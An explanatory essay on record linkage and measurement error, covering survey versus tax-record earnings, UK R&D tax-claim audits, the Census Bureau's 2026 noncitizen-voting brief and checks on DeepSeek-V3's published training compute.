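Meyer and Wu's correction lowers the poverty rate, measured on income before taxes and benefits in kind, from 11.4 to 8.5 percent. That is about twice the reduction in the bureau's second release. The two projects cover different years, and Meyer and Wu do not adjust for the income of households that refused the survey, an adjustment that tends to raise the poverty rate. The two projects also use different methods for wages. Bee and colleagues choose a source for each kind of worker without looking at the individual's two figures, and they note that earlier work with the Comprehensive Income Dataset sometimes took the larger of the two. If both figures contain random error, always taking the larger one overstates income on average.

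### Two sources and no known truth

In *Estimating Measurement Error in SIPP Annual Job Earnings*, Abowd and Stinson (2011) started without assuming that either the survey answers or the tax records were right. They linked survey answers about 197,337 jobs in the 1990s to W-2 data, first by the worker's Social Security number and then by the employer's name. They ignored pay when matching because pairs chosen for similar pay would automatically agree.

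Average pay was higher in the records than in the survey answers for every group compared by race, sex and education. The gap was largest among white men with graduate degrees, who averaged about $44,000 a year in the survey and almost $59,000 in the records. These men may have forgotten annual bonuses or not counted certain benefits as wages. For more than half of them, someone else had answered the survey for at least one month of the year.

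Abowd and Stinson's model divides the variation in pay into parts associated with the worker, the employer and the year, and a remainder that appears in only one source. Variation that appears in both the survey and the tax records is probably real. The remainder may be error, but it may also be real income that one source missed, such as a bonus that appears only on the W-2 or a cash tip that appears only in the survey.

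Abowd and Stinson therefore treat true pay as a weighted average of the survey answer and the tax record. If all the weight goes to the record, the men with graduate degrees understated their pay by nearly $15,000. If it all goes to the answer, the record is too high by the same amount, and with equal weights each source is wrong by half that amount. The published version of the study, *Estimating Measurement Error in Annual Job Earnings* (Abowd and Stinson, 2013), states that researchers must choose these weights in advance unless there has been a "truth audit", such as an inspection of the employer's own books. The same difficulty would arise if an outsider's estimate of training compute differed from the developer's figure.

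### What a few false matches can do

False matches do more harm when the records contain amounts than they did in the yes-or-no food-benefit example. Imagine 100 workers, half earning $40,000 and half $60,000, who all answer the survey correctly. The computer links 96 of them to the right tax record and four to strangers:

| Workers | True pay and answer | Pay on the linked record | Apparent error in the answer |
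|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | $40,000 | $40,000 | None |
| 48 | $60,000 | $60,000 | None |
| 1 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 too low |
| 1 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 too low |
| 1 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 too high |
| 1 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 too high |

Average pay is $50,000 in both sources, but the squared correlation between answers and records is only 0.58. It would be 1 if every link were right. An analyst who trusted the records would conclude that the answers were full of errors. The analyst would also find mean reversion, because everyone with a $90,000 record would seem to have understated their pay and everyone with a $10,000 record would seem to have overstated it. On average, each extra $1,000 on the record goes with only $600 more in the answer.

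Studies that treated administrative records as true had repeatedly found mean reversion in survey answers. Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, showed that this pattern largely disappears under a model that allows for false matches. They used data on 400 Swedish workers aged 50 or over. In their model, a linked record shows either the worker's true earnings or a stranger's. An answer may be exact, contain an ordinary error, or contain an ordinary error plus another that is often much larger. They estimated the probability and typical size of each kind of error by finding the values that best fit the observed pairs of answers and records.

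The estimated false-match rate was 4 percent, the same as in the invented example. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021), in *Measurement Error in Earnings Data*, used the Swedish estimates to calculate how well each source tracks true earnings. The squared correlation with true earnings was 0.49 for the tax records and 0.69 for the survey answers. The tax records were the worse source overall because 4 percent of people were matched to the wrong record, even though the records were exact for the other 96 percent in this model.

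Combining the sources raised the figure to 0.98. The best method relies on the record when it shows ordinary earnings and largely disregards it when the earnings are far from the average. In the invented example, it would largely disregard the records of $10,000 and $90,000. The 0.98 is probably too optimistic for real workers because it comes from simulated data that fit the model.

To fit the model, researchers must also decide how many people have exactly correct figures in both sources, usually by counting pairs that almost agree. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, found that some British results changed with this choice, but the survey remained more reliable than the tax records across the range they tried.

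The Swedish model still treats correctly linked records as free of error. Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, dropped that assumption and fitted an extended model to data on nearly 6,000 people each in Austria and the United Kingdom. They estimate that 43 percent of correctly linked records in Austria and 32 percent in the United Kingdom contain some error. The survey answers were again more reliable than the records. Their squared correlation with true earnings was 0.80 in Austria and 0.82 in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the records.

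The estimated false-match rate was 3.6 percent in Austria and 2.9 percent in the United Kingdom. Bollinger and colleagues had expected fewer false matches in Austria, which links people by a national identifier and found records for 99 percent of respondents. The United Kingdom used names, postcodes, sex and birth dates, and found records for 71 percent of the people who had consented.

One possible explanation is that the model classifies other errors as false matches. In the Austrian data, the records it treats as belonging to the wrong person show typical earnings of about €1,900 a year, compared with €23,000 for the respondents. Randomly chosen workers would typically earn much more than €1,900, so some of these records may belong to the right person but omit most of the year's pay. The model cannot easily distinguish these incomplete records from false matches, though fixing a false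 match means correcting the linkage and fixing an incomplete record means correcting the employer's report.

### Linkage and coverage in Canada

A record can also be missing altogether, even when the linkage rate is high. Canada's Longitudinal Immigration Database joins the government's immigration records to tax files. Statistics Canada's *Longitudinal Immigration Database (IMDB) Technical Report, 2019* reports that the agency linked 97.1 percent of the immigration records in that year's edition to its wider system of records on people. But only 84.6 percent of immigrants who had arrived from 1980 to 2018 had at least one tax file.

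For roughly one immigrant in eight, then, the agency had found the person but no tax file. Most of this gap is not a linkage failure. Only 57.2 percent of people who arrived before the age of 15 had a tax file. Among those who arrived before that age since 2010, the share was only 14 percent, because most were still too young to work. Recent adult arrivals may not have filed yet. Across all ages, 91.2 percent of people who landed in 1989 had a tax file, compared with 68.1 percent of those who landed in 2018.

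Better matching therefore helps only up to a point. Statistics Canada's *Longitudinal Immigration Database (IMDB) Technical Report, 2024* reports that the linkage rate rose from 55 percent in the 1995 edition to 97 percent in the 2015 edition. For the 2012 edition, the agency began using child-benefit files, which let it link many more immigrant children. That raised the linkage rate but not the share of immigrants with a tax file, since the children had filed no returns. A linkage rate of 97 percent also doesn't mean that 97 percent of the links are correct, because the rate includes false matches.

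Some apparent errors result from quirks of the tax system. In the 2014 edition, 212,500 immigrants had filed a tax return for a year before their official admission, although the database held no temporary permit for them. Statistics Canada found that 96 percent of these people had filed early for one year only, and that three-quarters had reported no income. Most had landed in the first months of a year, before the deadline for the previous year's returns, and had probably filed when they didn't need to. An analyst who didn't know this might suspect false matches or unauthorised work.

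The database does not record emigration either, so someone who has left Canada can look the same as someone who has stayed and stopped filing. The 2013 edition contained 1.90 million taxpayers who had landed between 1991 and 2000, but a 2011 national survey estimated that only 1.54 million immigrants from those years were living in the country.

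## British companies' research spending and their tax claims

When an AI developer reports its training compute, it has to decide which activities to count. British companies make a similar choice when they report their spending on research and development (R&D). Many report it twice, to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in a survey and to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, when they claim tax relief. Both bodies follow an international definition of R&D, which covers systematic work to increase knowledge or find new uses for it.

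The survey estimated business research spending at £26.9 billion for 2020. ONS (2022) compared this with companies' tax claims for 2020–21, which implied spending of £38.1 billion, 42 percent more. In most countries, surveys give the higher figure because some businesses do research without claiming tax relief.

Small companies accounted for all the recent growth in claims. They have their own relief scheme, open to companies with fewer than 500 staff and limited turnover or assets. Spending claimed under it rose from £6.5 billion in 2015–16 to £15.7 billion in 2020–21. Spending claimed under the expenditure credit scheme, which serves large companies and some smaller ones, fell from £26.3 billion to £22.5 billion over the same period. The totals could not show whether small companies were doing more research, whether more of them had heard about the relief, or whether more were claiming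 for work that did not qualify.

### What linking the companies showed

ONS and HMRC therefore shared their records on individual businesses. Businesses in both files had reported fairly similar amounts to each body, although in recent years their tax claims added up to somewhat more. A sizeable group appeared only in the survey, probably because they did research but did not claim. According to a follow-up article by ONS, more than 52,000 businesses in 2019 appeared in the tax file but not in the population the survey was meant to represent.

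Many of those 52,000 were small companies that ONS had never sampled in any business survey. ONS relied on questions in its other surveys, mainly the Annual Business Survey, to find businesses that did research. That survey goes to every business with at least 250 employees but only to a random sample of smaller ones. A small company that had never been picked could not get onto the research survey's list, and ONS did not adjust the published total to account for such companies. ONS had designed this system in the 1980s, when large companies did most of the research.

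Some of the 52,000 may have been missed matches, but the Annual Business Survey, without any linkage to tax files, also found far more businesses doing research than the list contained. The research survey had a large coverage error, and comparing the amounts reported by companies in both files would not have revealed it.

### Correcting the survey without using the claims

ONS decided against adding the missing companies' tax claims to its survey total because the claims include errors, fraud and some research done abroad, which the survey leaves out. Claims also miss many businesses, since about 30 percent of those that did research in 2021 did not plan to claim or were unsure. A change in the government's rules on eligible costs could also raise or lower claimed spending even if the research stayed the same.

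ONS instead used the Annual Business Survey, which asks businesses whether they do research but not how much they spend. ONS used the answers to estimate how many businesses of each size and type did research, then divided each estimate by the number of such businesses on the research survey's list. For software development by businesses with fewer than 100 employees, the ratio was 11.7, so ONS counted each pound they had reported as £11.70. For pharmaceutical research by businesses of that size, the ratio was 1.1. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, it was between 0.8 and 1.3 for every type of research except public administration.

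ONS calculated these ratios for 2018, the last year before the pandemic, and carried the corrected total forward at the survey's published growth rates. The correction raised the 2020 figure from £26.9 billion to £43.0 billion, so the old survey had missed more than a third of the corrected total.

The correction assumes that businesses missing from the list spend as much, on average, as similar businesses on it. If the missing small software businesses spent only half as much, the right multiplier would be about 6.4 instead of 11.7. ONS tested the assumption by linking businesses from both surveys to their tax claims and found that the average amount was the same for each group.

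ONS also roughly estimated what the rejected option would have produced for 2018. It started with the old survey total and added the claims of companies found only in the tax file. It then subtracted claims from the finance sector, which the survey mostly did not cover, and the estimated amounts for overseas research, error and fraud. The result was similar to the corrected survey figure but lower, as it should have been, because the corrected figure also allows for businesses that do not claim.

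This check was possible only because ONS had not used the claims in its correction. If it had calculated the new total from the claims, the total and the claims would have matched closely even if many claims were false.

The correction is less reliable for individual industries than for the whole country. ONS gives the example of a ratio of 9 to 6, or 1.5. If sampling error means that the first number could be between 8 and 10 and the second between 5 and 7, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.14 to 2. ONS therefore published fewer breakdowns and asked its regulator to suspend their official accreditation.

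### Auditing the claims themselves

A company supplies the figure in its own research claim, and a larger figure brings it more tax relief. The claim is therefore an administrative record but not an independent one, like the self-employed plumber's tax return. This makes it weaker evidence than most of the income tax records in the American studies, which came from employers.

The 2022 comparison mentioned this weakness, citing HMRC's estimate that error and fraud made up 4.9 percent of the cost of the reliefs in 2021–22, or £469 million. The estimate for the small-company scheme was 7.3 percent.

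HMRC had meanwhile begun to audit claims chosen at random. HMRC (2023) describes the first round, in which compliance officers fully audited 500 claims that small and medium-sized businesses had made in 2020–21. With 97 percent of the audits finished, HMRC raised its estimate of error and fraud for that year from 3.6 to 16.7 percent. It estimated the rate for large businesses separately, from past claims and compliance results.

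A second round covered 2021–22, the same year as the 4.9 percent estimate. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts the rate for that year at 17.6 percent overall and 25.8 percent in the small-company scheme. The amount nearly tripled, to £1.3 billion. The percentage rose even more because the later estimate is a share of £7.6 billion, while the earlier one implies that the reliefs cost about £9.6 billion.

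Random selection matters because HMRC's ordinary checks concentrate on claims that look risky. In 2023–24 it carried out 9,700 such checks, and 77 percent led to an adjustment. That percentage therefore cannot be applied to claims in general. A random sample avoids this problem, but a small one gives imprecise results. About half of the claims in the first round contained an error. If the sample was a simple random one, chance alone could have moved that share by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

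Most of the errors did not look like fraud. Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of the claims they examined. In a quarter of the claims, they found no qualifying research but had no specific reason to think the company was trying to cheat.

More than 90 percent of claimants use an agent, and some agents charge a share of the relief. In HMRC's invented example, an agent suggests to a restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief, and the agent keeps £1,600. A year later, HMRC asks for the full £4,000 back, with interest. An adviser can thus have a motive to overstate a claim that the company signing it believes is correct.

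Small claims were the least accurate. In the small-company scheme, HMRC estimated that 78 percent of the value of claims for less than £10,000 of spending was wrong, compared with 13 percent for claims of £1 million or more. But claims for at least £100,000 accounted for about four-fifths of the money wrongly claimed, so an auditor who checked only the smallest claims would miss most of the loss.

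Comparing the two files could not have exposed these errors. A restaurant that regards its recipes as research may give the same figure to both ONS and HMRC. Many of the smallest claimants had never received the survey, so ONS had no second figure to compare with their claims.

An audit can find such errors because someone outside the company decides whether the work qualifies. But the audit is not fully independent, because officers rely partly on the company's own documents and HMRC has an interest in refusing relief. Companies can ask a separate HMRC team to review a decision. That team completed 251 reviews in 2023–24 and upheld the original decision in 214 of them.

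HMRC has also tied claims to a figure that companies have reason to keep low. For accounting periods from April 2021, it caps the relief it will pay out to a small company at £20,000 plus three times the company's payroll tax bill. Companies report both the claim and the payroll tax themselves, but they can raise the cap only by reporting and paying more payroll tax, so a false claim becomes more expensive if it needs a higher cap.

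An AI developer near the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the opposite motive, to understate its compute, because a lower figure avoids extra duties. The equivalent of an HMRC audit would be to inspect the computing logs of a training run or repeat a safety test on the developer's model. So few companies train models of this size that an inspector could visit all of them and choose training runs at random.

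### Whether the audits undermine the correction

The audits also suggest that wrong claims explain only part of the original £11.2 billion gap. If companies wrongly claimed the same share of spending in 2020–21 as they did of relief (24.4 percent in the small-company scheme and 3.6 percent in the expenditure credit scheme), about £4.6 billion of the £38.1 billion did not qualify. The remaining £33.5 billion is still £6.6 billion more than the £26.9 billion in the old survey.

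The higher error rate also does not directly affect the £43.0 billion, because ONS did not calculate that figure from the claims. But it weakens one of the checks, in which ONS used average claims to confirm that businesses missing from its list spent as much as those on it. If the missing businesses exaggerated their claims more, they spent less on average than the listed businesses even though they claimed the same amount, and the corrected figure would be too high.

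### Error and fraud after 2021–22

HMRC responded to the audits by demanding more evidence. Before August 2023, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. Since then, every claim has needed a form with further details. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to about 40,300 for 2024–25. The government also made the small-company scheme less generous, so the form does not explain the whole fall.

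HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025) reports that the number of claims fell by 26 percent in 2023–24, but the spending they covered fell by only 1 percent. The largest falls since 2021–22, of more than 70 percent, were in four sectors, including hotels and restaurants, retail, and real estate.

Estimates of error and fraud fell too, but HMRC had to revise its first estimate substantially for each of these three years:

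| Tax year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | 4.9% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 13.3% | 9.9% |

The first estimate for 2022–23 was a projection from the earlier audits. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reports that it was too high and gives the later figure as £759 million. HMRC projected a rate of 7.8 percent for 2023–24 in its 2024 report, and 5.9 percent, or £481 million, for 2024–25, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. Random audits take about two years to produce a result, so the newest rate is always partly a forecast of how well HMRC's own measures have worked.

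HMRC projects a further fall in its 2025–26 annual report, published in July 2026, according to ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits HMRC's accounts, still considers the problem material and qualified its opinion on the 2025–26 accounts because of fraud and error in the research reliefs. The NAO's head has raised concerns about these reliefs every year since 2019–20, the first year for which HMRC produced an estimate, according to the tax publisher Ross Martin.

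### Whether the two totals now agree

ONS replaced its temporary correction with a new survey, beginning with spending in 2022. It expanded the sample in Great Britain from 4,000 businesses to about 37,000, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Spotlight on Quality Assessment*. ONS later concluded that 20,000 would be enough. It now draws the sample from the whole national business register, so a small company no longer needs to have answered another survey to be selected.

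ONS now uses the tax file to help choose which companies to survey. According to ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025), the sample always includes the 400 companies with the largest tax claims and the 400 that reported the most research in the previous survey. ONS selects the rest at random. A false claim could therefore get a company surveyed, but it would not add a false amount to the survey total.

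Businesses spent £57.0 billion on research in 2025, according to the latest survey. The release, as reported in Financial News' *UK business R&D rises 4.3% to £57.0bn* (2026), implies about £54.7 billion for 2024, compared with the £55.6 billion that ONS first published. The regulator has restored full accreditation to the detailed breakdowns. R&D tax credit claims for 2024–25 correspond to £51.0 billion of spending, according to Ingham's *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (2026), but HMRC will revise that figure as late claims arrive.

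| Period and version | Survey | Tax claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, old survey | £26.9bn | £38.1bn | Claims £11.2bn higher |
| 2020, corrected survey | £43.0bn | £38.1bn | Survey £4.9bn higher |
| 2024, new survey | £54.7bn | £51.0bn | Survey £3.7bn higher |

The survey now shows about 7 percent more spending than the tax claims, which fits the usual international pattern. The table does not give a continuous history, though, because ONS has paused its attempt to extend the new series to years before 2022. The £43.0 billion therefore can't be compared directly with the newer figures.

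The two totals still measure different things, and Business Quarter's *UK business R&D spending reaches £57bn* (2026) notes that they are not directly interchangeable. HMRC does not deduct error and fraud from its statistics. If 5.9 percent of the £51.0 billion is wrong and another 5 percent pays for research abroad, as in 2019–20, about £45 billion remains. The survey total would then be about £9 billion higher, and research that businesses do not claim for would have to account for much of the difference. The published totals are closer partly because incorrect claims and overseas research offset some of the unclaimed spending.

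## The 2026 link between voter files and immigration records

In August 2026 the US Census Bureau used record linkage to count people who had apparently voted in a federal election as noncitizens, which is illegal. People who register to vote generally swear that they are citizens. The bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), a seven-page brief with no named authors, gives the results of linking a commercial list of people who voted in the 2020 presidential election to immigration, visa and social security records.

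The bureau classed over 128 million voters as citizens and over 24,000 as noncitizens. President Donald Trump wrote the same day that this proved he had won the election. The records do not prove that, because they do not show how anyone voted and the numbers are too small. In Georgia, which Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes, the bureau counted 400 noncitizen voters. It is harder to judge whether the 24,000 figure is roughly right.

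### The rule for counting a noncitizen

The bureau began with everyone who appears in a federal file of noncitizens, such as those covering green cards, visas, foreign students, deportations and holders of Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers. It then searched for evidence that the person was a citizen by election day, such as a naturalisation oath, a record of birth in the United States or a passport. If it found none, it counted the person as a noncitizen voter. The bureau also accepted an undated citizenship code as evidence, even though such a code doesn't show that the person was a citizen by election day.

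The brief illustrates the rule with two invented voters. One received a green card in 2005 and naturalised in 2015, so the bureau clears her. The other received a green card in 2016 and has no citizenship record anywhere, so the bureau counts him. The second case is easy because few people can naturalise so soon after getting a green card. The difficult cases are people who arrived decades ago and whose naturalisation is missing from the files. The brief does not break down the 24,000 by arrival date.

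Payne (2026), in *Census Bureau 'Beginning Analysis' Did NOT Find Over 24,000 Potential Noncitizens Voting*, points out that failing to find proof of citizenship is not proof of noncitizenship. No federal file lists every citizen, whereas a state's food-benefit file lists everyone the state paid.

Of the voters the bureau linked with the highest confidence, 96.4 percent had a documented citizenship record. If that 96.4 percent is the 128 million, another 4.8 million linked voters had no such record. Most of them are probably citizens born in the United States, and the bureau left them out of the count because they did not appear in a noncitizen file either. But an immigrant whose naturalization is missing from the files could still appear in a noncitizen file and be counted.

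*The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* (Richer, 2026) reproduces comments by Gabriel Sterling, of the Georgia secretary of state's office, about children who became citizens automatically through a parent. Sterling notes that many never took an oath or received a certificate. A passport would prove their citizenship, but not everyone has one.

The rule cleared about 63,800 voters who had once held green cards and had naturalised before the election. A cruder comparison would have counted them all. Still, the number is surprisingly small. Van Hook and Bachmeier's records implied that 4.9 million people who had arrived since 1990 were living in the country as naturalised citizens by 2010. If only a third of them voted in 2020, that would be 1.6 million voters. The bureau must have handled most naturalised voters in some other way that the brief does not explain.

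Among voters with a green-card history, even moderate gaps in the citizenship files would matter. If the files lacked evidence for one in ten of those who had naturalised, the 63,800 would be only nine-tenths of that group, and about 7,100 of the 24,000 would also be citizens.

### How the bureau assigns keys

To compare a voter with these files, the bureau first has to give the voter's entry a Protected Identification Key. Wagner and Layne (2014), in *The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)*, describe how it does so. If an entry includes a Social Security number, the computer looks it up and checks that the name and birth date agree well enough. If there is no number, or the check fails, the computer searches in stages:

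1. The address search compares name, birth date, sex and address with more than 1.2 billion reference entries. It typically starts within one household and widens to an area that shares the first three digits of a postcode.
2. The name search drops the address and relies mainly on name and birth date.
3. The birth-date search allows for further errors, such as a first name and surname in the wrong order.
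4. The household search looks for people who live with someone the computer has already linked.

An entry that receives a key at one stage skips the later stages. The scoring follows Fellegi and Sunter, but uses one cut-off instead of two, so clerks do not normally review doubtful pairs. The bureau sets the cut-off high to limit false matches. It also discards links to people who had died, and all the candidate matches for an entry if it cannot tell which is best.

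The voter list came from Data-Clear, a company in Virginia. Its president, Carolyn Carlson, confirmed that the list contained no Social Security numbers, according to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Every voter's key therefore had to come from one of the searches. The 2010 census did not collect Social Security numbers either, and Wagner and Layne report that the system assigned keys to 93 percent of the entries that had enough information to search. So David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, went too far when he told NPR that census data cannot reliably be matched to voter data at all. But this case needs far greater accuracy than most uses of the system.

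### Measured false-match rates

Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, measured how often the searches assign the wrong key. They took entries whose Social Security numbers the bureau had verified, removed the numbers and ran each search. They counted a false match when a search returned a different key from the verified one.

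| File | Address search | Name search | Birth-date search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2011 | 0.005% | 0.262% | 0.177% |
| Indian Health Service, 2011 | 0.050% | 0.714% | 0.392% |
| Commercial data, 2010 | 0.185% | 4.177% | 6.604% |

The commercial rates for the name and birth-date searches are probably higher than they would be in normal use. Layne and colleagues ran every entry through each search separately, while in practice most entries receive a key from an earlier stage. The commercial data were also unusually poor. One company supplied no day of birth, and half of the other's birth-date fields were blank.

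In another respect, the test was too easy, because it used only entries with a verified Social Security number, which tend to have accurate names and dates too. Layne and colleagues wrote that files without these numbers needed more research. The voter list is one of those files. The 2026 brief cites their study but gives no false-match rate for its own links.

The bureau counted only "high-confidence classes of match", which should remove many of the weakest links, but the brief does not identify those classes. If they include only the strictest rounds of the address search, the closest measured rate is 0.146 percent, from the commercial data.

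### The arithmetic of rare events

The 24,000 flagged voters are about 0.02 percent of the total, so a false-match rate that would hardly matter in the food-benefit check could account for all of them.

If 0.2 percent of the 128 million links gave a voter someone else's key, 256,000 links would be false. If one in ten of those wrong keys belonged to a person with a noncitizen record and no evidence of citizenship, the bureau would count 25,600 noncitizen voters even if none had voted.

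Both rates are assumptions, but plausible ones. The first is close to the 0.185 percent that Layne and colleagues measured in commercial data, and equals the rate that field checks found for the 1990 census. The second is close to the noncitizen share of the population in the bureau's records for 2020, which was 9.5 percent. But wrong keys are not random. The computer may match a father to a son with the same name at the same address, and both are likely to be citizens, which would make one in ten too high. The rate could be too low for citizens whose names are common among recent immigrants.

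The result changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumed false-match rate | False cases if 1 wrong key in 10 belongs to an uncleared noncitizen | False cases if 1 in 50 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, as in the Medicare address search | 640 | 128 |
| 0.05%, as in the Indian Health Service address search | 6,400 | 1,280 |
| 0.2%, close to the commercial address search | 25,600 | 5,120 |

False matches explain almost none of the 24,000 if the voter list links as accurately as Medicare's file, but they might explain nearly all of them if it links only as accurately as the commercial data.

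*Experts skewer new Trump administration analysis claiming noncitizens voted in 2020* (Nissenbaum, 2026) quotes Justin Levitt, an election law specialist at Loyola Law School, who argued correctly that a false-positive rate of 0.019 percent would be enough to reduce the finding to zero. Levitt also noted that most of the error rates in the 2014 study are higher than that. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a false match produces a false positive only if the wrong key belongs to an uncleared noncitizen. If one in ten wrong keys does, the false-match rate has to reach about 0.19 percent to account for the whole count.

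The search for citizenship evidence protects against some false matches but not others. If the computer attaches a stranger's immigration record to a citizen's key, the citizen's own birth record or passport will usually clear them. But if it gives the voter's entry the wrong key, the bureau looks up another person's documents instead of the voter's. Missed matches can also create false cases, because the bureau can't use the record of a naturalisation oath to clear a voter if that record never received a key.

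The true number could also be higher than 24,000, although the brief provides no evidence that it is. The list omits about 8 percent of the ballots cast, and the bureau left out voters whom it could not link with high confidence. Noncitizens may have cast some of the omitted ballots or be among the voters left out.

The flagged voters' countries of birth do not show whether they were noncitizens. Mexico accounts for 3,800 of them, Canada for 950, Jamaica and the Philippines for 900 each, and Germany for 700. China and India account for 250 each, though far more noncitizens in the United States come from either of those countries than from Jamaica or Germany. False matches could produce this pattern, because a Canadian or Jamaican immigrant is more likely than a Chinese one to share a name with a voter born in the United States. The pattern could also come from real votes by long-settled residents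 who wrongly believed they were citizens, or from lawful votes by people who had become citizens as children.

Any search for a rare event in a very large file has this problem. An auditor searching millions of AI sessions for a few serious incidents would also need to know the search's error rate before interpreting the count.

### What former staff and the states said

Amy O'Hara, who once headed the Census Bureau centre that published the 2014 studies, told NPR that the brief contains no measure of variance and no discussion of bias. She also asked whether some links join different people with the same name in the same state. Misty Heggeness, a former bureau economist whose work the brief cites, objected most to the lack of named authors, because the bureau normally names authors and does several rounds of testing. A bureau employee told NPR anonymously that career staff had not done the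 analysis and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Neither the bureau nor the institute responded to NPR's questions. If the employee's account is true, it is a reason to examine the work closely, but it does not show that the number is wrong.

State reviews provide better evidence about the number itself. Richer lists results from Michigan and Utah, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen Georgia voters yields few results* (2026) reports Georgia's:

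| State | Census Bureau's count for 2020 | State's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 600 | 15 noncitizens who voted in the 2024 general election |
| Utah | 100 | 13 noncitizens who had voted since 2018 |
| Georgia | 400 | About 430 possible noncitizens who had voted at some point in 30 years |

The periods differ, and a state can find only the noncitizens whom its own sources reveal. Georgia's results show how much the sources matter. A 2024 audit found 20 noncitizens on the rolls, nine of whom had voted. The review two years later added data from the Department of Homeland Security and a state audit, and found about 430 people whom the state describes only as possible noncitizens. Either the earlier audit missed hundreds of people or the later list includes many citizens.

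Lists of this kind have often shrunk when officials checked each name. In 2021 the technology firm Cyber Ninjas used commercial data to flag 34,278 voter records in Maricopa County, Arizona, as problematic. County officials, whose response Richer oversaw, agreed with 37 of those findings. Iowa cut its list of possible noncitizens on the rolls from more than 2,100 to 277, of whom 35 had cast ballots that the state counted in 2024, according to PolitiFact. In Georgia, investigators looked into a Macon man who had voted six times since 2020 and found that he had become a citizen in September of that year. His wife said he had sent the county his certificate the following month.

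Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, wanted to check the bureau's 400 cases in the same way, so he wrote to its acting director, George Cook, to ask for the identifying information behind them. By September his office was still questioning the number and had not reported receiving any data.

The bureau seems to have published no second instalment, correction or reply to its critics by early December 2026. According to the brief, over 32 million voter records remain to be analysed, and Trump predicted the total would "explode". At the rate so far, 32 million more records would add about 6,000 people. But the 32 million appears to be the number of ballots cast minus the 128 million confirmed citizens, and about 13 million of those ballots have no entry in the Data-Clear list. Many of the remaining voters are probably people the bureau could not link confidently, so a count based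 on them would be less reliable than the first.

The bureau could measure the error without waiting for those records. It could draw a random sample of the flagged cases, as HMRC did with research claims, and check each one against the original registration and immigration papers. A sample of 300 would estimate the share of errors to within about six percentage points.

### Confidentiality and enforcement

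Such an audit would have to take place inside the bureau or under its confidentiality rules. The American Statistical Association quotes a 1954 law that bars officials from using information supplied under the census law for anything but "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". A law Trump signed in 2019 also requires statistical agencies to protect the "exclusive statistical use" of people's responses. The association argues that the voting analysis violates these laws and the bureau's quality standards. It has called on the bureau to stop the work and withdraw the brief. House Oversight Democrats (2026) made a similar demand in September.

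The bureau bases its case on older statutes that let it compile statistics on crime. The brief also has the form of a statistical publication, with only rounded counts and those below 15 hidden. According to the brief, the analysts never saw names. The bureau reports totals by state and does not accuse any individual. The association objects mainly to the purpose of the work, which it considers far outside the bureau's mission.

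Raffensperger's request shows why the two purposes are hard to separate. A state cannot investigate 400 possible crimes without names, but if the bureau supplies the names, records that people provided for other reasons could become evidence against those people. Statistical agencies normally avoid this dilemma by publishing results that don't require anyone to act on individual cases.

The bureau bought even the voter list for a different purpose, under a 2024 contract to improve its surveys and the census, including by finding ways to deal with households that do not respond. Carlson told reporters she was surprised to learn of the list's new use.

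People may respond by giving the bureau less information. O'Hara, in *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting*, warns of "enormous perception risks", and she told NPR that anything casting doubt on the bureau's motives could harm the 2030 census. AI developers would have a similar reason for caution if a body collecting their incident reports for statistics could also pass them to a regulator that can impose fines.

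Nobody has yet measured how the voting analysis affects survey answers. The closest evidence comes from the 2019 trial of a citizenship question, which made some households with noncitizens less likely to respond and more likely to leave people out. Brown and Heggeness also found that the question led more people to abandon the online form, and that households with noncitizens skipped the question much more often than households of citizens.

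That trial measured the effect of a question, which people can see and leave blank. Linkage happens later, where respondents can't see it, so those who are worried can avoid it only by withholding the name, birth date or address used for matching, or by not responding at all. If noncitizens do this more than other people, the bureau will be able to assign keys to fewer of them, and its records will become least reliable for the group that the voting analysis was meant to count.

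## DeepSeek's published training compute

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek unsettled financial markets with AI models that rivalled some of the best American ones. Its model DeepSeek-V3 reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. That figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training run in unusual detail. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) noted that no other maker of the new "reasoning" models had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

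DeepSeek has replaced V3, but V3's published compute figures are still a good test of how much an outsider can check when the developer is the only source.

### Checking the figures against each other

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, the active parameters, for any one token. DeepSeek gives these figures:

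| Item | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion |
| Tokens in pre-training, the main stage of training | 14.8 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 chip-hours |
| Later stages of training | 124,000 chip-hours |
| Assumed rent | $2 per chip-hour |
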